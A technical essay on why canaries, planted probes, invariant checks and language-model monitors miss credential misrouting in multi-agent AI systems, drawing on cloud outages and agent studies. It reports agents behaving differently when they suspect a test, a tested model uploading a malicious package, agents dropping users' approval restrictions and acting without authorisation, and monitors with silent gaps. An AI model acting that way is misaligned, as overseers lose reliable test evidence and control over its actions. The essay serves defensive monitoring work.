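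Engineers who expect false alarms may dismiss a real one. At Meta, an engineer retried a change that had crashed the machines it reached, apparently assuming that the first failure was noise. Software that compared the attempts detected the pattern and warned the engineer to stop, which Meta credits with preventing a major outage. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)* describes an earlier case in which an engineer ignored a failed canary test and the change caused crashes.

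### Two changes that reached everyone at once

A staged release failed to catch the faulty code behind Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025. According to Google's incident report, available in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a feature on May 29 to Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorised and within quota. They rolled it out region by region, but the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. On June 12, a policy change introduced unintended blank fields. The database copied them worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

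Engineers began investigating within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. They disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, though one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Nearly all of the detection delay came before the first crash, because the error had been in the code for two weeks without being triggered. Google concluded that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the error in staging. It also promised to distribute such data in steps.

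Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on November 18, 2025, after a change to database permissions. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change let database users see details of tables they could already access indirectly. A program that built a file for detecting bots did not distinguish these tables from the main ones, so it listed many entries twice. Engineers were applying the permission change gradually, but the program rebuilt its file every five minutes and sent each version to the whole network. The bad file exceeded a limit in the software that handled customers' traffic, and the software crashed.

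Customers began to get errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Finding the cause took much longer. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering, which led engineers to suspect an attack. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was responsible, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

For customers on Cloudflare's older traffic software, the same file caused no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots turned away many real people, while those who ignored the score saw no sign of a problem. If all customers had used the older software, a monitor that counted errors might have found nothing.

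Cloudflare already released software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, but its *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that configuration changes skipped those stages. By 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an outage that began when a cleanup program sent a query with an empty value. The server treated the query as a request for every block of addresses that customers had brought to the network, and the program began deleting them. Because it deleted them one after another, engineers were able to stop it after about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline. Cloudflare's tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but not a program making changes on its own.

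These faults disrupted traffic, so a short canary would probably have caught them if it had included the data that triggered them. To catch the payments fault, the canary would also have had to monitor a metric that the fault changes.

### The payments fault in a canary

Suppose the payments company gives the new cache setting to 5% of its workflows for six hours. At 20,000 delegated calls a day, the canary receives 250. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of calls, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* calls is

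1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The system sends the wrong credential on 0.5% of calls, so the chance that the canary contains at least one such call is about 71%. Only 0.02% of calls produce a harmful result, so the chance that the canary contains one of those is about 5%.

A clean result from so few calls is weak evidence. With 95% confidence, *n* calls without an event rule out only rates above about 3/*n*. For 250 calls, that limit is 1.2%, which is 60 times the rate of harmful calls.

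| Event | Share of calls | Chance of at least one in 250 calls | Clean calls needed to exclude this rate | Time needed at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call with the wrong credential | 0.5% | 71% | About 600 | About 14 hours |
| Call with a harmful result | 0.02% | 5% | About 15,000 | 15 days |

A canary with half the traffic would receive 15,000 calls in a day and a half. Whatever the canary's share of traffic, 15,000 calls with the faulty setting include three harmful ones on average, so a larger canary shortens the wait, but the same amount of harm happens sooner.

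All of these figures assume that somebody or something recognises the event. Error rate and latency would not change, because all 250 calls succeed at normal speed. Even if every harmful call produced an error, the error rate would rise only from 1% to 1.02%, assuming 1% of calls already failed for ordinary reasons. The company would need about two million canary calls, more than five years' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google's own estimate of the risk from a canary also leaves out harm of this kind, since it counts only lost availability and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks.

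Comparing the credential on each call with the calling worker's own would give the canary a metric that changes when permissions are misrouted. The comparison has a definite right answer, so it would also suit a system troubled by false alarms. But the same check could run on all traffic, so the canary would mainly limit how many calls go wrong before engineers reverse the change.

### Why agent traffic is hard to sample

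The 71% figure assumes that each workflow runs entirely in the canary or entirely in the control. If a load balancer assigned each call separately, the chance of finding a misdirected call among the 250 would fall to about 6%. The old and new cache settings file credentials under different labels, so the reader would get the wrong key only if the earlier payment call had also landed in the canary, which would happen one time in 20. For systems in which several workers process one job, Google recommends keeping the whole job in the same group.

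Even then, the calls are not independent. If each affected workflow made five of the reader's misdirected calls, the canary would have only about a 22% chance of receiving any of them.

Google also advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If invoices usually wait overnight for approval, a workflow that starts during a six-hour canary will not reach payment before the canary ends. The reader will not yet have gone back for a receipt, so the canary will contain no misdirected calls.

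Agents in the canary and control groups may share a memory or workspace. A reader in the canary might copy a supplier's bank details into a shared note, and a drafter in the control might then include them in a payment proposal. A monitor that counted proposals containing bank details could find them in both groups and report no difference. Google warns that the canary and the control can deteriorate together and recommends absolute limits as well as comparisons. Here, the limit could be zero proposals containing bank details.

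Because language models vary from run to run, two groups with identical settings will differ somewhat by chance. Meta tests its health checks by comparing identical groups, and an agent developer could measure ordinary variation in the same way. Another approach, which Google calls teeing, sends a copy of each real request to the canary so that both versions get the same input. This can be dangerous with agents that act, because a copied request could pay an invoice twice unless the company replaced the payment service with a dummy.

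Releasing a change to employees first, as Cloudflare does, can miss permission faults because employees often have wider access than customers. A change that gives everyone an employee's access might make no difference until it reaches the public.

Some faults also appear only under full load. Suppose the cache returned another worker's credential only when the service that issues new ones was slow. A canary on a quiet afternoon would pass, and the fault would first appear at the end of the month, when most invoices fall due. A rare fault can become common after an unrelated change, as happened when Anthropic adjusted its load balancing in 2025.

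### Requests that the system should refuse

To test the reader's permissions, the company could plant requests, called probes, to open a test supplier's bank details, change its address and release a one-cent payment. The service should refuse all three. If it grants any of them, the test fails and reveals the excess access.

The probe has to take the same route as a real call. A test program that sends the request straight to the service with the reader's own credential will get a correct refusal, because it bypasses the cache. A reader that makes the request in a workflow without a payment will also get a refusal. Thousands of such probes would pass and give no evidence about the fault.

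A test request that follows the right path needs only one attempt, because the service grants it every time under the faulty setting. The company could run the two-role test in production and have the reader request the test supplier's bank details instead of a receipt. Repeating the test regularly can also catch a setting that somebody changes after release or that differs between staging and production.

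An engineer who doesn't know which path causes the fault could mix test requests in with the reader agent's ordinary calls. If each test request has a 0.5% chance of picking up the wrong credential, the company needs 200 on average to find the fault, and about 600 for a 95% chance of finding it.

| Kind of probe | Probes per day | Mean time to find the fault | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
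| Follows a payment with a forbidden lookup | 24 | 30 minutes | About 1 hour |
| Sent at random points | 24 | About 8 days | 25 days |
| Sent at random points | 100 | 2 days | 6 days |
| Sent at random points | 600 | 8 hours | 1 day |

One well-chosen probe an hour finds the fault sooner than 600 random ones a day. But choosing it is difficult, and the same difficulty limits validation before release. The choice is easier for a company that has already had a misrouting, because it can repeat the sequence that caused it. This would be a regression test, which Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes as a way to stop old bugs from returning.

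A worker whose own credential grants too much access is easier to find than one using the wrong credential. The excess access is always present, so one test request for each forbidden action is enough to detect it. Most of the effort goes into listing those actions.

To catch a lost restriction, the company would plant a whole task. It could ask the orchestrator to prepare a batch of test payments and wait for approval, then check whether any worker tried to pay. At the average rate for two-level trees in MasDrift (11.7%), 25 planted tasks would have a 95% chance of producing at least one unauthorised action. But a test that looked only for payments would always have passed the GPT-5.6 Sol teams with one level of supervision, which often lost the restriction without acting on the loss. If the test also compared the handoff with the original request, three tasks would have had a 95% chance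 of revealing the loss in those teams.

### Side effects and agents that recognise a test

When a fault is present, the probe performs the forbidden action. Google warns that artificial requests to a billing system could cause card companies to charge real customers. The payments company can reduce the danger by using invented suppliers, worthless bank details and an account that it owns. It could also test only whether the reader can open records, never whether it can release money. That would be safer, but a service may check the two permissions separately, so the test could miss a fault in the permission to release money. Google also notes that artificial traffic in general leaves dangerous paths untested when it avoids them.

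Probes can also interfere with the system. The test payment puts a powerful credential into the cache, so it needs its own workflow, where no real reader will pick the credential up. Planted refusals fill the security log and make real ones harder to find. Hiding every entry from a test account would be risky, because a real call might carry that account's credential by mistake. It is safer to give each probe a random identifier and hide only the entries that match a list of probes sent. Engineers also need to check that the probe fails when the fault is present, which they can do by switching on the faulty setting in staging.

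To test a credential lookup, engineers can have an ordinary program make the planted call from the reader agent's place in the system. The language model then can't affect the result by recognising the test. If engineers instead ask the agent to open the bank details, it may decline because its instructions forbid this. No call then reaches the service, and a careless test would record a successful refusal even if the agent's effective permission was too wide. The test therefore has to record whether the agent or the service refused.

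Tests for lost restrictions must include the model because they examine its messages. A one-cent invoice from "Test Supplier 1" is easy to recognise as artificial. If an agent takes more care when it suspects a test, it could keep a restriction during the test and then drop the same one from a real request. Suspicion might also make an agent less careful. The model that uploaded a malicious package during Anthropic's security tests had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated.

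Engineers can make planted tasks harder for agents to recognise by copying the wording, amounts and timing of real ones. But the closer the imitation, the more likely staff are to mistake a planted invoice for a real one and pay it. A list of planted invoices that staff can consult but agents can't would reduce that risk. The company can check whether agents treat planted tasks differently by comparing how often handoffs keep the user's restriction in planted tasks and in similar real ones. If agents keep it noticeably more often in the planted tasks, passing those tests is weak evidence of how they handle real invoices.

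## Can invariant checks on the running system catch it?

A check that compares each credential's owner with the worker using it would reveal the cache fault at the first misdirected call. Three other reasonable checks would miss some or all of the harmful calls.

Unlike a planted test request, an invariant check runs on real calls, so nobody has to guess which sequence of work triggers the fault. But somebody still has to choose the right condition, and the system has to supply the information needed to test it.

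### Four candidate conditions

Suppose a user's request passes along a chain of agents. Let *A*₀ be the authority that the user grants, meaning a set of permitted actions, and let *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on be the authority that each later agent receives. Four conditions then seem worth checking:

- Attenuation: no agent passes on more authority than it received. For every handoff, *A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ.
- Binding: the credential on a call belongs to the worker making the call. For a worker *w* using a credential *k*, owner(*k*) = *w*.
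- Scope: every action falls within the original request. If the request covers the set of actions *S*, then each action *a* satisfies *a* ∈ *S*.
- No drift: the running setup matches the declared one. At every time *t*, running(*t*) = declared(*t*).

Under attenuation, each agent's permission set lies within the one before it. Gallo (2026) proves in *Proof-of-Continuity* that the last set therefore lies within the first, so no agent can exercise a permission that the user did not grant. This limits what the whole chain can do, but it doesn't determine which agent may use each permission.

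### Why attenuation passes

The payments company's orchestrator legitimately holds the authority of all its workers, because it has to hand that authority out. When the cache gives the reader the payments credential, the call carries the payments worker's authority instead of the reader's. Both lie within the orchestrator's authority, so a check that compares the credential with the orchestrator's authority passes.

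The same is true of any two workers under one orchestrator. Each worker's authority came from the orchestrator, so swapping their permissions can never give either worker more authority than the orchestrator holds. Narrowing the payments credential would help in other ways, but it would not change this result.

The reader still has more authority than the orchestrator gave it, so the fault does break the attenuation rule. To detect that, the check would have to compare *P* with *R*, which requires knowing that the reader made the call. The credential can't show this because its history is a genuine chain from the user through the orchestrator to the payments worker.

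### Scope, drift and binding

Suppose the user asked the company's agents to pay the month's approved invoices and file the receipts. Paying an invoice requires the supplier's bank details, so opening them falls within the request, and the scope check would miss it whichever worker did it. The check would catch the reader correcting a supplier's record, because the user didn't ask for corrections.

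A separate scope for each sub-task, such as "fetch this receipt", would catch both. But a person or model has to derive each one, and the MasDrift defence that narrowed the rules at every handoff also blocked much of the work the tasks required. A scope check is better suited to lost restrictions. If software keeps payments outside *S* until the user approves them, the limit holds even when the orchestrator leaves it out of a message.

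The drift check passes because the engineer changed the declared setting and the running cache follows it. The workers' written roles also match the ones the platform has loaded. The company would find a mismatch only if it declared what the reader may do and compared that with what the reader's calls do, which also requires knowing which calls are the reader's.

All 100 misdirected calls a day violate the binding condition, including the 96 that do no harm. The table shows how each condition performs against the three forms of misrouting.

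| Condition | Reader gets the payments key | Worker inherits all its orchestrator's access | Handoff omits "wait for approval" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the restriction is part of the recorded authority |
| Binding | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Scope | Fails only for actions outside the request | Passes until the worker does something outside the request | Fails when a worker tries to pay |
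| No drift | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of the four would flag an over-privileged worker before it acts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a stricter form of attenuation, in which each agent must receive less authority than the one before it. That would stop a worker from inheriting every permission, but a worker that inherited 999 out of 1,000 would still pass.

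### Two calls that a service cannot tell apart

The payments worker opens a supplier's bank details with its own key. A few minutes later, the reader opens the same details with the same key. Gallo proves that a service can't allow one of these calls and refuse the other if it considers only the action, the record and the caller's authority, because these are identical for both calls. To separate them, the service has to use some information about the steps that led to each call.

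No change to the service's rules would therefore fix the problem in the payments system. The service needs another input that differs between the two workers. An identifier for the worker or its handoff would help, but an identifier for the user's request would not, because both workers serve the same request.

Gallo models a single line of steps and leaves branching chains, such as an orchestrator with several workers, to future work. Gallo also leaves open how a system would prove that one step caused the next. The result shows what information a check needs, but not how to obtain it reliably.

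### What current frameworks record and enforce

Dantuluri and Sundi compared agent frameworks against eight requirements. Under these requirements, authority should be traceable to a person and narrow at every handoff. Each credential should work only for the program that received it and expire soon. Keys should change regularly, and cancelling a grant should take effect throughout the chain. The system should keep a complete log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and software outside the language model should make the access decisions.

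By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly meet some of them. They tie each token to one tool server, so a token for the payments service can't open a mailbox. This doesn't help in the running example, where both workers use the same service. MCP also doesn't require authority to narrow as it passes from one agent to another. The paper marks MCP's audit trail as absent in one table and partial in another.

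Other work supports the general finding. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit that found no default check on individual calls in LangGraph, LlamaIndex or Stripe's agent toolkit. They also cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any login. In a review of agent authorization covering 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which a person could reliably trace every important action, limit it to what they had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

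Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program between the agents and their tools, that enforces binding. At each handoff, it issues a new token tied to the receiving agent's program. When the agent calls a tool, the broker checks that the token and the program match. If the reader presented the payments worker's token, the broker would refuse the call. Each decision takes about 2.6 millionths of a second, so checking all 20,000 daily calls would take about a twentieth of a second.

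The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 direct attacks. In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the rightful holder's identity, as both authors had expected. Similar misuse could happen by accident if all three of the company's workers ran inside one program with one identity, because a token tied to that program would work for any of them. The broker has not yet run inside a real framework or with a live model.

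Two other designs treat authority as something that changes during a task. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) distinguishes the authority an agent received, *D*, from the part it may use at the moment, *E*, and requires *E* ⊆ *D*. If an agent earlier in the chain is compromised, *E* shrinks for the agents that depend on it, even though their credentials remain valid. The cache fault doesn't involve a compromised agent, so *E* would not shrink. The design also assumes that the system can already identify the agent behind each request. One of its rules would help, though, because it makes the system refuse a call when required information about the chain is missing.

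Tallam calculates an agent's authority as the permissions common to every grant in its chain. For the reader agent, this correctly gives *R*. But if the system takes the chain from the credential, it calculates the payments worker's authority instead. Tallam observes that existing policy engines usually keep only the most recent caller in a chain, so they lack the information needed for this calculation. Neither design has results from a live deployment.

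A check should also be independent of the agents it covers. Zou and colleagues point out that Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents. A fault or attack that altered that process could affect both an agent's call and the check on it.

### Rules learned from past failures

Engineers may not think of the binding condition until something has gone wrong. Lou and colleagues, who studied silent violations in distributed systems, looked for a way to learn such conditions from past failures.

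One of the study's examples is a temporary record in ZooKeeper that should disappear when the program that created it disconnects. Four bugs broke this guarantee: two operations that collided, updates in the wrong order, a mistake in error handling and an unexpected change to a server's clock. Developers usually add a test after each repair, but the test typically reproduces only the bug they just fixed. In 73% of the 109 failures in the study, a test already covered the guarantee that failed.

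The researchers' tool, Oathkeeper, tries to recover the general rule from the specific test:

1. It runs the test on the faulty version and the repaired version, recording operations and changes of state.
2. It fits the records from the repaired version to 18 templates, such as "whenever *p* happens, *q* follows".
3. It keeps the rules that the faulty version breaks.
4. It discards any rule that the system's other tests contradict.
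5. It checks the remaining rules every second on the running system.

Oathkeeper learned 285 rules for ZooKeeper, 1,209 for HDFS and 150 for Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. Lou and colleagues then reproduced seven newer failures, which developers had introduced 9 to 34 months after the old ones. The rules caught six, in under a second on average, although the underlying bugs were different. Between 4% and 12% of the rules that came into use raised false alarms. The researchers chose newer failures that broke guarantees related to those the old failures broke, so the result doesn't show how the tool would perform on an unfamiliar kind of failure.

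A later comparison was less favourable. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) reproduced 20 silent failures from four systems. Oathkeeper's method caught five of them, and a method that looks for fixed relations between a program's variables caught three.

The new tool, T2C, caught 15 failures. It takes an ordinary test, replaces the specific values with variables, and applies the test's final check whenever real traffic goes through the same steps. Together, T2C and Oathkeeper caught 18, so the methods partly complement each other. Most of the useful tests were years old when the failures appeared. T2C missed failures when no test covered the broken guarantee or when the relevant test was poorly written.

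The payments company could use its two-role test this way, checking every real workflow in which the reader fetches a receipt after a payment instead of a single test invoice. The check would catch the fault even if the engineer had skipped the test before release. But someone would need to have written the test already, and the check would have to record each caller's role. Oathkeeper would also need an earlier credential mix-up to learn from.

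### Where and when to check

Many guarantees have to hold long after the operation that created them. In 40% of the failures that Lou and colleagues studied, the system met the guarantee at first and violated it later. A platform that checks credentials only at the start of a session could miss a wrong one fetched an hour later.

The check may not need information from the whole system, since a single component had enough to detect 74% of the failures. In the payments system, that component could be the cache. If each credential request includes the worker's role, the cache can compare that role with the credential's owner before returning the credential. The setting that files credentials by workflow would then make the cache refuse the request instead of silently returning another worker's credential.

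Blocking a call that fails a check turns excess access into missing access, which somebody may report. MongoDB's developers made a similar choice when they left internal checks on in the released product, and MongoDB had the lowest share of silent failures among the nine systems, at 20%. But for some users, it crashed after an upgrade because a check failed. A payments company might prefer to start with alerts and block calls only after it has found the legitimate exceptions.

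### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent runtime

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed record of silent failures in an agent system. It describes 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026, in which something had failed while every automated indicator stayed normal. The system is a personal assistant that runs on a single Mac. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers, and sends its results to its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its rules.

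Wu gives the length of the silences as 13 hours to 60 days, although one outage in the paper lasted nine hours. The paper sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The production machine behaved differently from the development machine | 1 | An older command shell disabled a monitoring program's own alarm |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component couldn't find a settings file and ran without its filter for five days |
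| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner only as a "Bad Gateway" message |
| False content took the place of the error | 4 | Error messages became a news analysis |
| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was blocked | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

None of the 22 is a clear case of one worker using another's credential. The 13-hour silence comes closest to privilege misrouting. An agent saved a "task complete" note under a file name that the runtime reserves for control instructions. While the file contained text, the model answered every message with a code that the gateway removed before delivery, so the owner received nothing. In effect, the agent's permission to write files also let it mute the whole system. The fix stopped agents from writing to such files with their general tools.

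The 60-day failure involved too little access. macOS blocked scheduled programs from writing backups to an external disk. The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned empty results, which were recorded as normal. A denied permission can therefore last as long as an excessive one if nobody sees the denial in a form they can recognise. The 60 days also include several weeks of investigation in which six explanations were tested and rejected, so the owner must have known about the failure for part of that time.

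### Errors that became plausible text

In the incident behind the paper's title, a malformed character caused several requests to a model to fail, and a logging function sent the error messages into the same channel as the job's data. The next model was looking for themes across the owner's notes, but it found the error messages instead and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The owner received it as a routine digest. A change of a few characters fixed this by sending log messages to a separate channel.

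Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". Another such failure directly concerned permissions. The system had stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to give a background program access to the entire disk.

The paper's own account shows that a conventional program caused one of the four incidents in this class, although the paper attributes all four to models completing polluted text. After a call to a model failed, the program sent leftover headings as if they were a weekly review and recorded that the model had worked.

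### Who found the failures, and what the checks missed

Wu estimates that a person reading the system's output found about 70% of the failures. Typical clues were a digest that looked thin or a message that never arrived. The owner also set aside half an hour a week to review the output without writing any code.

In the payments example, where the receipts look normal, a reviewer would need to see the calls and their credentials as well.

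Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated audits already in place at the time could have prevented them. None could have done so fully, and two could have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

The zero is weak evidence of how often audits work, because the collection includes only incidents in which the automated indicators stayed normal. Any failure that the audits caught in time was left out. The 13 is a judgement about whether new checks would work, not a count of recurrences that they stopped. Together, the figures support the modest conclusion that checks written after a failure are much better at catching that failure again than at catching a different one. Oathkeeper's results also suggest this.

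The study has other limits. Wu designed, owns and runs the system, and Anthropic's Claude helped build it, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent reviewer classified the incidents. The study covers one system with an unusually attentive owner, so it can't establish how common each kind of failure is elsewhere, and it omits failures that were still silent when it ended. The incident reports and code are public, so others can check the counts.

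### Proving that a check works

For months, 67 of the system's automated checks ran empty code and reported success. The program that ran them looked for their instructions in one field of a file, but somebody had written them in a field with a different name. These 67 were about one in 12 of the final count of 827 checks.

Wu discovered this through sabotage testing, which means breaking a rule on purpose to see whether its check raises an alarm, then undoing the damage. One new check raised no alarm when tested, and investigating why led Wu to the other 67. Sabotage testing also exposed checks that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and found only their own copy of it.

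A binding check could also fail without raising an alarm. If it takes the worker's name from the credential, it compares the credential with itself and always passes. If the name is missing from both records, a poorly written check may treat the two blanks as a match. Running the two-role test in staging with the faulty cache setting would expose the first mistake, and a call with no worker's name would expose the second. Both tests should raise an alarm, and an ordinary call should not. Repeating them after each change to the logging would show whether the check still receives the information it needs.

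Checks can also cause failures. Wu built a program to compare the declared list of jobs with the running schedule and correct any differences. Because of a formatting mismatch, it added the same job again on three occasions. The program now only reports differences.

### When a language model does the checking

Some conditions are hard to express as an exact comparison, particularly whether a handoff preserves the meaning of a request. A company might instead have a language model read every call and flag suspicious ones. Suppose the model flags 80% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

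Of the payments company's 20,000 daily calls, four are harmful. The monitor flags 3.2 of them on average, along with about 200 ordinary calls. The share of its alarms that are real is

3.2 / (3.2 + 200) ≈ 1.6%

At five minutes an alarm, reviewing them all would take about 17 hours a day. If staff had time for only 20 randomly chosen alarms a day, they would find a real one about every three days. Detection would again take days, even though the monitor usually flagged a harmful call within hours.

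The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 6,250 for half the alarms to be real. A second monitor with the same error rates could recheck the flagged calls and leave about two false alarms and 2.6 real ones a day, but only if the two monitors make independent mistakes. That is unlikely when both use similar models and the same log. The binding check would raise 100 alarms a day, all of them real if it identifies workers reliably, and they would be easy to group because they share a cause.

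Exact checks can also produce too many false alarms. On ZooKeeper, T2C was wrong in only 1.3% of its checks, but that came to 403 false alarms in half an hour. Nearly all came from checks based on two tests, so engineers could remove most of the false alarms by switching those checks off.

A monitor's alarms are much more reliable when the fault is common. In MasDrift's teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents with one level of supervision, 63.5% of runs lost the user's restriction. If a monitor with the same assumed error rates judged whole runs, about 99% of its alarms would be correct. In the three-level Gemini teams, only 1% of runs lost the restriction, so about 45% of the alarms would be correct. A company therefore needs to know roughly how often a fault occurs before it can judge whether a monitor is worth running.

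A model that monitors other models can also develop silent faults. Each day, a model in Wu's system criticises the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but wrongly reported that a text had been cut short, because it had received only a sample.

Any check also has to receive the calls it is supposed to examine. Outside reviews in 2026 found coverage gaps in AI laboratories' monitoring of their own agents. In the payments system, a binding check inside the cache would miss calls from a worker that kept its own copy of a key. The company could look for such gaps by comparing the number of calls in the payment service's log with the number the check examined.
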